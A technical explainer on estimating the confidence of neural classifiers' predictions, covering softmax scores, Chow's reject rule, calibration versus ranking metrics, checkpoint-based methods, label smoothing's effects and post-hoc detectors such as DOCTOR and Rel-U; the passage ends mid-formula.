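# Separating uncertainty estimation from prediction in neural classifiers

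## What a confidence score is for and where it can come from

A neural classifier is a network that has learned from labelled examples to assign one of K labels to an input, such as a diagnosis to a scan or a subject to a news story. It assigns a label to every input, and the label alone does not show whether it is correct. A confidence score is a number attached to a single prediction that is higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. With a good score, a hospital can let the software file the high-scoring scans and pass the others to a radiologist. A misclassification detector, or detector for short, is any function that scores how likely a given prediction is to be wrong, so a higher detector score means lower confidence.

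The idea is older than deep learning. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as statistical inference, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In today's networks, the most common score is a by-product of the last computation that produces the label, but training for correct labels distorts it. Engineers can instead train a network to produce labels and confidence together, or freeze a finished classifier and add a separate detector that leaves every label unchanged.

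### From input to label

A classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the input, say the pixel values of a photograph, into an internal vector of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. The last layer computes K weighted sums of the features, one for each label. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

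pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the label with the largest pₖ. That largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), also called the softmax response. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) traces its use as a confidence score for neural networks to work from 1995 and 2000. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline for detectors.

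If a classifier with three labels produces logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the first label, with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.66. Doubling all three logits raises the MSP to 0.86 but doesn't change the label, because the label depends only on which logit is largest, while the MSP also depends on how far apart the logits are. Two classifiers can therefore give every input the same label but different confidence scores, so it makes sense to treat confidence as a separate problem.

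### The ideal score, and what to do with it

What number ought the score to be? For a classifier h and an input x, the natural target is the probability that h's label for x is correct:

η(x) = P(h(x) = Y | X = x)

Here Y is the true label. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this quantity the correctness posterior. It depends on the classifier as well as the input. Suppose that among blurred photographs of a certain kind, seven in ten show a cat and three in ten show a dog. For the same photograph of this kind, a classifier that outputs "cat" has an ideal confidence of 0.7, and one that outputs "dog" has an ideal confidence of 0.3. No data set contains η(x), because a labelled example records only whether the prediction was right on that occasion. Any score is therefore an estimate built from many similar inputs.

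If η(x) were known, it would be simple to decide whether to use a prediction or withhold it (abstain). Let the loss be 1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction and d for an abstention. Accepting the prediction then has an expected loss of 1 − η(x), the probability of error, so abstaining whenever this probability exceeds d minimizes the expected loss. This is Chow's rule, named after Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With d = 0.2 and three inputs whose error probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, the rule accepts the first two predictions and abstains on the last, for an expected total loss of 0.40. Accepting all three would give 0.55, and abstaining on all three would give 0.60. With two equally likely labels, d has to be below 0.5, since otherwise a coin toss has an expected loss no greater than that of abstaining.

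To apply the rule, we only need to know whether the probability of the chosen label is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for two classes that when d is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

Costs are often hard to state, though. A hospital may find it easier to set a tolerable error rate among accepted predictions and accept as many as possible, or to fix the number of scans its staff can review and minimize errors among the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's: accept when the prediction's expected loss is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if many inputs fall exactly on the threshold, accept a fixed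 fraction of them at random. The proof covers any fixed classifier, not only the best possible one, with the threshold applied to that classifier's own expected loss. A score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true expected loss is therefore enough to build the optimal policy, given a suitable threshold, even if the score's values are wrong.

Chow's original version depends more on accurate probability estimates, because it fixes the threshold in advance at a probability of 1 − d. If the estimates are off, the threshold is in the wrong place. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

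### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Predictions go wrong for different reasons, and a confidence score can reflect one reason but not another. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, divides the reasons for abstaining into ambiguity and novelty.

An ambiguous input lies in a region where the classifier cannot learn the correct relation between inputs and labels. The classes may overlap there because the input lacks the information needed to tell them apart, as with the blurred photograph. Or the model may be too simple, as when a straight line has to separate two classes whose boundary is curved. Adding more training examples of the same kind does not fix either problem.

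An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data. Examples include a scan from a faulty machine, an object that belongs to none of the K classes, and an image constructed to mislead. Softmax is poorly suited to such inputs because it divides a total probability of one among the known labels. The resulting probabilities show how the labels compare for a given input, but not how usual the input is. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%.

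A classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs, so detecting them is a different problem from detecting errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two problems separately, and one of their language experiments shows why. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested whether the MSP could identify words from other sources. In random pairs, a correctly tagged newspaper word had a higher MSP than a word from a tweet 80% of the time, but a higher MSP than a word from a blog only 61% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The MSP nearly failed to detect the blog text, but blog prose resembles newspaper prose, so the tagger may well be right about most of it. If so, its confidence should be high. Novelty affects the ideal score η(x) only to the extent that it makes errors more likely.

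### Where the estimator can sit

Hendrickx and colleagues also sort these systems into three arrangements by how data flow between the classifier and the part that decides whether to accept, which they call the rejector.

A separated rejector shares no information with the classifier. It usually works as a filter that passes only accepted inputs to the classifier. It can be added to any classifier, including an existing one, and it saves computation because the classifier never runs on rejected inputs. The reason for an abstention is also easy to trace. However, the rejector cannot use the classifier's actual mistakes. A filter that has learned what ordinary scans look like can reject an unusual one, but to catch an ordinary-looking scan on which this particular classifier tends to fail, it would have to reproduce the classifier's behaviour without access to the classifier. Hendrickx and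 colleagues found only a handful of works that attempt this, and most separated rejectors handle only novelty.

A dependent rejector runs after the classifier and uses something the classifier has computed, such as its softmax output or the input's distance from the decision boundary. The simplest example compares the MSP with a threshold. This arrangement can deal with ambiguous inputs, and it too can extend an existing classifier. However, if the classifier's outputs look the same for right and wrong predictions, a threshold on them cannot tell the two apart. Engineers also normally train the classifier first, on all the data, so it cannot specialise in the cases that the rejector will later accept.

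An integrated rejector combines the classifier and rejector in one model, which returns either a label or an abstention. Each part can adapt to the other during training, and the classifier can use its capacity on the inputs it will have to label. This approach requires a purpose-built training procedure and detailed knowledge of the classifier, and changing how often the system abstains can require retraining. It is also unsuitable for someone who has a validated classifier and may not change its labels.

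Post-hoc detectors, the modules that engineers add to a frozen classifier, mostly belong to the dependent group. Although such a detector has its own weights and training and cannot change a label, it is not "separated" in the survey's sense, because it normally takes the classifier's logits or features as input. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that the confidence function can also be a different model altogether, unrelated to the classifier and unable to affect its predictions.

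A rejector that runs independently of the classifier can still be trained with it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system by Asif and Minhas (2020) that trains the two networks together with a joint loss, after which the rejector runs entirely on its own. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by how they produce the confidence function. Some methods add an "abstain" label to the classifier, others train a selection head (a small output module on the shared layers) alongside label prediction, and others compute a score from the classifier's output. Only the last group works on a network that someone else has already trained.

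### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match observed accuracy, so that 80% of all predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 are correct. It has good ranking quality if correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones. The ideal score η(x) is calibrated and gives the best achievable ranking, but other scores can have one property without the other.

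Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing between predictions because it is always the same. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. These scores are poorly calibrated, since the correct probabilities would be 1 and 0. But an investor who acts only on predictions scored 0.6 makes no mistakes, whereas with model A one trade in twenty goes wrong however selective the investor is.

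The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Model A has an ECE of zero, while Model B has a gap of 0.4 in both of its bins and therefore an ECE of 0.4. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a more extreme example, a model that returns just above 0.5 for every positive case and just below 0.5 for every negative one. This model separates the cases perfectly, but its probabilities carry almost no information when taken at face value.

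Real classifiers show the same split in a milder form. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it erred on about 5% of the test images. Its average MSP on those errors was 80%, which is far too high as a probability of being right. But in 93% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one had the higher MSP. The classifier is a decade old, but researchers still use the MSP as the reference score for newer methods, as Rabanser and Papernot did in 2025.

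The two faults also differ in how easily engineers can repair them. Recalibration after training usually means fitting a rising function that maps raw scores to observed accuracies on held-out data, which are labelled examples the classifier did not train on. Because this function preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts the same inputs as before at any given coverage and so makes the same errors, as Rabanser and Papernot stress. (Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, is a partial exception because it can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes.) *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that calibration is fixable, while discrimination is hard to improve. Its evidence concerns how well models separate the classes, a slightly different task from spotting errors, but the pattern is similar. Support vector machines,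 an older type of classifier, ranked second overall on the study's calibration statistic, but they and logistic regression ranked between 15th and 17th at telling classes apart.

When a detector uses a threshold on a score to decide which predictions to accept, its performance depends only on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness (*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, 2026). Ranking therefore matters most for this use, but calibration is still essential when a person reads the score itself, or when the system is not allowed to abstain and must report accurate probabilities instead.

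### Measuring a ranking: ten predictions

For a system that can abstain, coverage is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score is useful, also raises selective risk. Galil and colleagues plot selective risk against coverage for a small network on CIFAR-10, using the MSP as the score. The error rate is about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage.

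For example, a classifier might make ten predictions, of which the 4th, 7th and 10th most confident are wrong. Accepting the predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, traces the whole curve.

| Predictions accepted | Newest prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | correct | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
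| 5 | correct | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | correct | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 8 | correct | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | correct | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counted as half (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). Seven correct predictions and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The errors in places 4, 7 and 10 have three, five and seven correct predictions above them, so 15 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. An uninformative score would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. Galil's model A gets 0.5 because all its pairs are ties, and model B gets 1.

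AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.675, and dividing by ten gives an AURC of about 0.167. Franc and colleagues offer a concrete reading of this figure: it is the error rate to expect if someone else picks the coverage at random. (Hendrickx and colleagues use the same initials for the area under a curve of accuracy, where higher is better.)

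Part of that 0.167 comes from the classifier's errors, since no score could bring the AURC to zero while three of the ten predictions are wrong. The best possible order puts the errors in places 8, 9 and 10. The selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of 0.7 and afterwards 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, for an AURC of about 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum and call the remainder the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is about 0.103 here. They also approximate the minimum as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate at full coverage. This approximation is too crude for ten predictions, giving 0.050 instead of 0.065, but on their 10,000 test images it differed from the exact value by only 0.00002.

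Subtracting the minimum matters when the classifiers differ. With many predictions, model A has an AURC of 0.05 and model B has about 0.23, so B looks much worse even though its confidence scores order its predictions perfectly. Their E-AURCs are about 0.049 and 0, respectively. But Galil and colleagues found that E-AURC still varies with accuracy, so it is safest for comparing several scores on the same frozen classifier, where the labels, and therefore the minimum, are identical.

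AUROC and AURC also penalise the same mistake differently. In the table, the error in place 4 counts towards the selective risk at every coverage from 0.4 upwards and contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.167. The error in place 10 contributes 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. Benchmarks still differ in which measure they report.

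All of these figures compare a score's ranking with one that can be made only after the true labels are known. Suppose instead that the ten inputs were equally ambiguous, each with a 0.7 chance that the classifier's label was right. The ideal score would then be 0.7 for all ten. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and if three of the classifier's labels were again wrong, breaking ties at random would give an average E-AURC of about 0.235, more than twice that of the imperfect ranking in the table. A poor result can therefore come from label noise that no detector could remove.

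## How training biases a classifier's own confidence

Label noise limits how well any confidence score can perform, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) usually performs below that limit. Part of the shortfall comes from training. Engineers train a network until it predicts labels well, and by then the ranking of its most confident predictions may already have started to get worse.

### What happens after the label is right

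Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For one example with label y, this loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of that label. Its derivative is p_y − 1 for the labelled class's logit and pₖ for every other logit zₖ. Each training step moves the logits against the derivative, which raises the labelled class's logit and lowers the others. The steps shrink as p_y approaches one, but they never reach zero.

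If the first label is correct for the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.42 to 0.15, and tripling them cuts it to 0.05 and raises the MSP to 0.95. The classifier already predicted the correct label, so neither change makes it more accurate on this example.

In principle, cross-entropy is a good loss for learning confidence. If thousands of identical blurred photographs showed a cat 70% of the time, the average loss would be lowest when the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.7. But real photographs differ in small details, and each usually has only one label. A large network can use those details to fit every label separately, giving each one a probability near one. Clear and ambiguous training photographs then get almost the same confidence, so the scores no longer carry much information about how difficult the photographs were.

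### Easy inputs are learned early and ranked worse later

Confidence on new inputs also changes during training, though it saturates less completely. Geifman and colleagues tracked it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network for 250 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved its weights after each one. The finished network misclassified about 29% of the test images.

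By about epoch 25, the classifier correctly labelled the 100 test images with the highest final confidence, and their softmax values levelled off around epoch 80. Its confidence on the 100 images with the lowest final confidence kept rising until the end of training.

The researchers took the 5,000 most confident and the 5,000 least confident test predictions and used E-AURC to measure how well each snapshot ranked them. In the less confident half, the ranking improved throughout training, and the final network was the best. In the more confident half, the ranking improved until roughly epoch 130 and then deteriorated almost steadily, and the final network was among the worst. The selective risk at 50% coverage was about 6%, so the more confident half contained about 300 wrong predictions, which left plenty of errors to misrank.

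As training continues, a classifier can get worse at ranking its confident predictions on unseen data, even while its accuracy improves. Geifman and colleagues compare this to overfitting and attribute it to the order in which the network learns. Once the network fits the easy examples, their loss is small and the hard examples drive most of the weight changes. All inputs share the same weights, so these changes can also disturb the scores of the easy examples.

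A weakness of the experiment is that the final network's own scores define the two halves. This narrows the range of those scores within each half, which puts the final network at a disadvantage against earlier snapshots. That can't be the whole explanation, since the final network did best in the lower half despite the same disadvantage.

The pattern also depends on which score is used. A score based on the distance to training examples in feature space degraded much more on hard inputs than on easy ones. The general problem appears in other experiments too. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across different models and data sets, a network's ability to separate its errors from its correct predictions overfits easily during training, which the paper calls "reliable overfitting".

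### Bias here means a wrong order

Geifman and colleagues use "bias" to mean a departure from the ideal ranking, mainly among highly confident predictions. In statistics, the word usually means that an estimate is too high or too low on average.

Suppose networks C and D both assign confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 to three equally common kinds of input. The true probabilities of a correct label are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for network C, but 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for network D. Both networks are overconfident by about 0.03 on average. Network C ranks the inputs correctly, so a non-decreasing function fitted on held-out data can correct its scores completely. No such function can do this for network D, because it would have to map 0.97 to 0.99 and 0.99 to 0.90. The best it can do is assign about 0.95 to every input, which removes the average overconfidence but also the ranking.

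### Two ways of using earlier snapshots

If an earlier snapshot of the network ranks the easy inputs better, it can supply their confidence while the finished network still supplies the labels. Geifman and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. Both score an input by a snapshot's confidence in the finished network's label, even if the snapshot would have predicted a different one.

Pointwise early stopping needs an extra set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It works through them from least to most confident:

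1. Rank the examples by the finished network's confidence and take the least confident third as a layer.
2. Calculate the E-AURC of every snapshot on this layer. Keep the best snapshot and record its highest score in the layer as a threshold.
3. Remove the layer, rank the remaining examples with the snapshot just chosen, and repeat until none are left.

A new input goes first to the snapshot for the lowest layer. If its score is at or below that layer's threshold, it stays in that layer; otherwise, it moves up to the next. The algorithm adds the layer's number to the score, so every input in a higher layer ranks above every input in a lower one.

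Averaged early stopping needs no extra labels. It takes k evenly spaced snapshots from the last 60% of training and averages their confidence in the final label. Inputs that the network learned early have high confidence in nearly all of these snapshots, so their average is higher than that of inputs it learned late.

The table shows how far each algorithm reduced the E-AURC of the MSP. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The pointwise results are averages over ten random splits of the original validation data, with 70% for choosing snapshots and 30% for evaluation.

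| Data set | E-AURC of the MSP (× 1,000) | Pointwise | Average, k = 10 | Average, k = 30 | Average, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | −6.0% | +0.7% | −6.1% | −6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | −18.2% | −18.3% | −21.7% | −22.1% |
| SVHN | 4.24 | −9.4% | −12.0% | −11.1% | −11.9% |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | −2.3% | −2.8% | −3.6% | −4.9% |

Applying the average to three other confidence scores helped in 39 of 42 comparisons, and all three failures occurred with only ten snapshots.

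Averaging noisy scores often helps whatever the source of the noise, so these gains alone do not show that the early snapshots hold better information. The pointwise algorithm provides stronger evidence because it uses a single snapshot for each input and still achieves most of the improvement. Both algorithms gained little on ImageNet, the largest of the four data sets.

A further test separates errors in how confidence scores rank predictions from average overconfidence. Geifman and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to convert scores into probabilities, once for the plain MSP and once for the average over 30 snapshots. Such a curve cannot reorder predictions. On CIFAR-100, the snapshot average still had a 23% lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), so recalibration had left an error in the MSP that averaging over snapshots partly corrected.

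Saving snapshots of a small network takes little disk space. The ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-18, whose roughly 11.7 million weights take up about 47 MB at four bytes each. Fifty snapshots take up about 2.3 GB. Pointwise early stopping searches 90 snapshots, which take up 4.2 GB. After the search, an engineer can delete all but the few snapshots it selected.

Computation is the larger drawback. With 7,000 labelled images and 250 snapshots, the pointwise search takes 1.75 million runs of the network. For a score that requires 100 runs per image, this rises to 175 million, so Geifman and colleagues tested this algorithm only with the MSP. The average takes far less computation to set up but more to use, because every new input must go through all k snapshots.

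### Counting disagreements between checkpoints

In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) use only a classifier's predicted labels, not its softmax values. They run an input through checkpoints, the copies of the weights that engineers save during training, and record which ones give a different label from the final network. Labels tend to settle early for training examples and correctly classified test inputs, while they more often keep changing for misclassified inputs. A disagreement late in training therefore suggests that the final label may be wrong.

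The main score is the average weight of the checkpoints that disagree, where each checkpoint's weight is 1 − t^0.05 and t is the fraction of training completed. A low score means low confidence, but the system always accepts an input with no disagreements. If checkpoints disagree at 10% and 20% of training, their weights are 0.109 and 0.077 and the score is 0.093. Another disagreement at 90%, with a weight of 0.005, lowers the score to 0.064.

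On CIFAR-10, with a classifier that erred on 6.1% of the test images, the disagreement score reduced the error rate to 1.83% at 90% coverage, and the MSP reduced it to 2.78%. Self-adaptive training, which changes the training loss so that the network also learns when to abstain, reached 1.90%. The disagreement score's advantage over the MSP was larger at strict error limits. For a selective risk of 0.5% on SVHN, it allowed 88% coverage, compared with 70% for the MSP. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints were enough for competitive results.

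However, averaging can make an input whose label was never stable appear safer than one with a single late disagreement. An input with one disagreement, at 90% of training, scores 0.005, while an input whose label differs at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% scores 0.043. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) presents a later version of the method that adds up the disagreements instead, weighting each by (t/T)^k for checkpoint t of T. A higher total now means less confidence. With k = 1, the two inputs score 0.9 and 4.5, so the one with a single disagreement appears safer, as it should.

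*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* illustrates the advantage of checkpoint disagreement over the MSP with two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As the clouds move closer together, a linear classifier's softmax confidence stays high over large areas, even though the labels there become increasingly random. The boundary between the classes also jumps from one training step to the next, so the checkpoints disagree in just those areas. On four image collections, the disagreement score beat the MSP and performed about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks, but needed only one training run.

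But counting disagreements can't detect an error when the network settles on the wrong label early and never changes it, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The signal also weakens when the late checkpoints are nearly identical, which can happen with very large networks or some learning-rate schedules. And much of the supporting evidence comes from the method's developers.

The same group found checkpoint disagreement especially useful in differentially private training, which adds noise so that the finished network reveals little about any one person's data. An ensemble must divide a fixed privacy allowance among its members, which makes each member less accurate, whereas checkpoints from a single private run use no additional allowance. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) found checkpoint disagreement the most competitive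 of the methods they compared.

They also showed that the training method can distort confidence without changing the predicted labels. They trained classifiers at three increasingly strict privacy levels on 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of another. The classifiers mislabelled the distant point at every level, but their confidence in the wrong label rose as the privacy level became stricter.

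### Label smoothing: better labels, worse ranking

Label smoothing changes the training targets so that the logits need not keep growing. Ordinary training sets a target of one for the labelled class and zero for the rest. Label smoothing spreads a share α of the labelled class's target equally over all K classes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these targets, which finite logits can achieve. The technique often improves accuracy, and engineers use it widely.

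Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in α, the amount of label smoothing. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage, but the smoothed networks soon did worse than the unsmoothed one as coverage fell. When selective risk was limited to 1%, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. Smoothing also worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence in street-scene segmentation, where the network labels each pixel. One smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road with very high confidence, while the ordinary network made the same mistake with much less confidence.

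Smoothing the true class probabilities does not change their order. If the correct label has probability η, its smoothed target is (1 − α)η + α/K, which rises with η. A network that reproduced these targets exactly would rank its predictions as well as before, so the damage to the ranking must come from inputs that the network fits poorly.

Xia and colleagues explain it by comparing the derivatives of the two losses. For the largest logit, smoothing adds the term

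α(η(x) − 1/K)

where η(x) is again the probability that the predicted label is correct. The part with 1/K is the same for all logits, and softmax ignores a uniform shift. What remains is a downward push of αη(x), which is stronger when the prediction is more likely to be right. Suppose two predictions have an MSP of 0.9 during training, but one has a 95% chance of being correct and the other 30%. With α = 0.1, the pushes are 0.095 and 0.030, so smoothing lowers the reliable prediction's top logit about three times as strongly.

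Cross-entropy still pushes the other way, lowering the overrated prediction and raising the underrated one. Smoothing multiplies this separating force by 1 − α. The derivation therefore shows the direction of the effect, but a force only 10% weaker does not by itself explain such a large loss of coverage.

The measurements support the proposed mechanism. In the smoothed networks, wrong test predictions had larger top logits than correct ones with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), while in ordinary networks the top logits of the two groups were roughly alike. Because of this difference, dividing the logits by their overall size after training can restore much of the smoothed networks' lost ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

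The explanation also implies that the damage is greater on inputs the network fits badly. Xia and colleagues tested this by mixing 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They accepted the most confident 10% of predictions from a ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

| Training | Photographs accepted (errors) | Sketches accepted (errors) | Error rate among all accepted |
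|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 7,940 (94) | 1,148 (74) | 1.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 7,422 (174) | 1,666 (296) | 5.2% |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 (225) | 2,280 (549) | 8.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 6,726 (258) | 2,362 (647) | 10.0% |

With α = 0.1, the errors among accepted photographs nearly doubled and those among accepted sketches quadrupled. The pattern was similar but weaker in a vision transformer, a different type of network, whose overall error rate rose from 1.4% without smoothing to 6.0% at α = 0.3. The effect was also weaker on small tables of customer data, possibly because the networks fitted such simple data well.

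Label smoothing can improve calibration while harming the ranking, because it lowers confidence overall and most networks are too confident. Other calibration methods also often bring average confidence into line with accuracy while making correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that most of the methods they tested were useless or harmful for detecting errors. They had more success with training that seeks flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes have little effect on the predictions.

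Someone who adds a detector later may not know about these training choices. Xia and colleagues examined public ImageNet classifiers that were accurate but poor at ranking their own errors, and found that many had been trained with label smoothing. The technique is so common on ImageNet that some papers do not mention using it.

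## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs alone

People who use someone else's classifier usually had no say in its training and have no snapshots from it. They have only the finished network's logits or probabilities. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the largest of the K probabilities and ignores how the remainder is split among the other labels. A detector can instead combine all K numbers, and the predicted labels stay the same because it never alters the logits. However, any such detector gives two inputs with identical logits the same score, even if their features differ.

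### Which corrections can reorder predictions

Recalibrating the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with a strictly increasing function keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. A correction can help the system catch more errors at that coverage only if it changes the order.

Temperature scaling sometimes does reorder them. Dividing all the logits by a constant T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature above one evens out the probabilities, and one below one sharpens them. With two classes, the new MSP is

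1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

where z₁ is the larger logit. This rises with the gap z₁ − z₂ at any temperature, so the order of the inputs can't change. With three or more classes, the MSP also depends on the remaining logits, and T determines how much they count.

The five-class predictions p = (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same MSP. (A real softmax never outputs exactly zero, but the last three values of p can be too small to matter.) At temperature T = 2, the top probability is about 0.55 for p and 0.38 for q, so p ranks higher. At T = 0.5, it is about 0.69 for p and 0.90 for q, so q ranks higher. If p were (0.61, 0.39, 0, 0, 0) instead, it would rank above q on the MSP but still below it at T = 0.5, so changing the temperature can reverse a ranking as well as break a tie.

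### Margins, entropy and DOCTOR

Several other scores also summarise the outputs. The softmax margin is the largest probability minus the second largest, and the logit margin is the same difference between logits. Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed two detectors. The first computes the sum of the squared probabilities, g = Σ pₖ², and flags an input when

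(1 − g) / g

exceeds a threshold. If someone drew two labels independently from the softmax probabilities, g would be the chance that they agreed, so the score gives the odds that they would disagree. The second detector uses the MSP in place of g and flags an input when (1 − MSP)/MSP is large.

| Score | p | q | More confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| MSP at T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 | p |
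| MSP at T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | q |
| Softmax margin | 0.20 | 0.50 | q |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.67 | 1.23 | p |
| DOCTOR, first score (lower is more confident) | 0.92 | 1.50 | p |
| DOCTOR, second score (lower is more confident) | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |

DOCTOR's second score always falls as the MSP rises, so the two scores rank any set of inputs identically. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, point out that the DOCTOR paper nevertheless reports different results for the two. They suspect numerical imprecision, because the original evaluation used only a limited number of thresholds.

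The other scores rank p and q differently. Entropy and DOCTOR's first score assign q lower confidence because it has probability on four other labels, while the margin assigns p lower confidence because it has one strong competitor. If the small probabilities in q reflect real doubt, q deserves less confidence, but if the classifier leaves a little probability on every label whatever the input, they are uninformative and q deserves more. Only labelled examples can show which is true of a given classifier. With two classes, all these scores rank inputs exactly as the MSP does.

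### Using gradients as well

Granese and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the totally black box setting, the detector has only the softmax probabilities. In the partially black box setting, it can also compute gradients, which measure how the score would change if each input value changed slightly. It uses them to shift every pixel by a small step ε, then runs the network on the altered image and computes the score from the new output. The label still comes from the original image. The idea of shifting the input comes from ODIN, a 2017 detector that combines it with the MSP and temperature scaling.

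The second setting requires gradients, which users can't compute if a remote service gives them only probabilities. It also requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each input. Granese and colleagues reported that DOCTOR outperformed earlier methods on image and sentiment data. With gradients, it reduced the false rejection rate, the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects, by up to 4%.

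### Rel-U: learning which confusions matter

MSP, margin, entropy and DOCTOR all treat labels as interchangeable. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog gets the same score as one of 60% cat and 40% truck, even if the classifier often mistakes dogs for cats and almost never mistakes trucks for cats. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, built a detector called Rel-U that learns such differences. Its uncertainty score is

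S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is a learned weight for the pair of labels i and j. If every pair of different labels has a weight of one, S equals 1 − g and ranks inputs as DOCTOR's first score does.

To learn the weights, Rel-U needs held-out examples that the classifier labelled correctly and others that it got wrong. It minimizes

(1 − λ) · (mean of S over correct predictions) − λ · (mean of S over wrong predictions)

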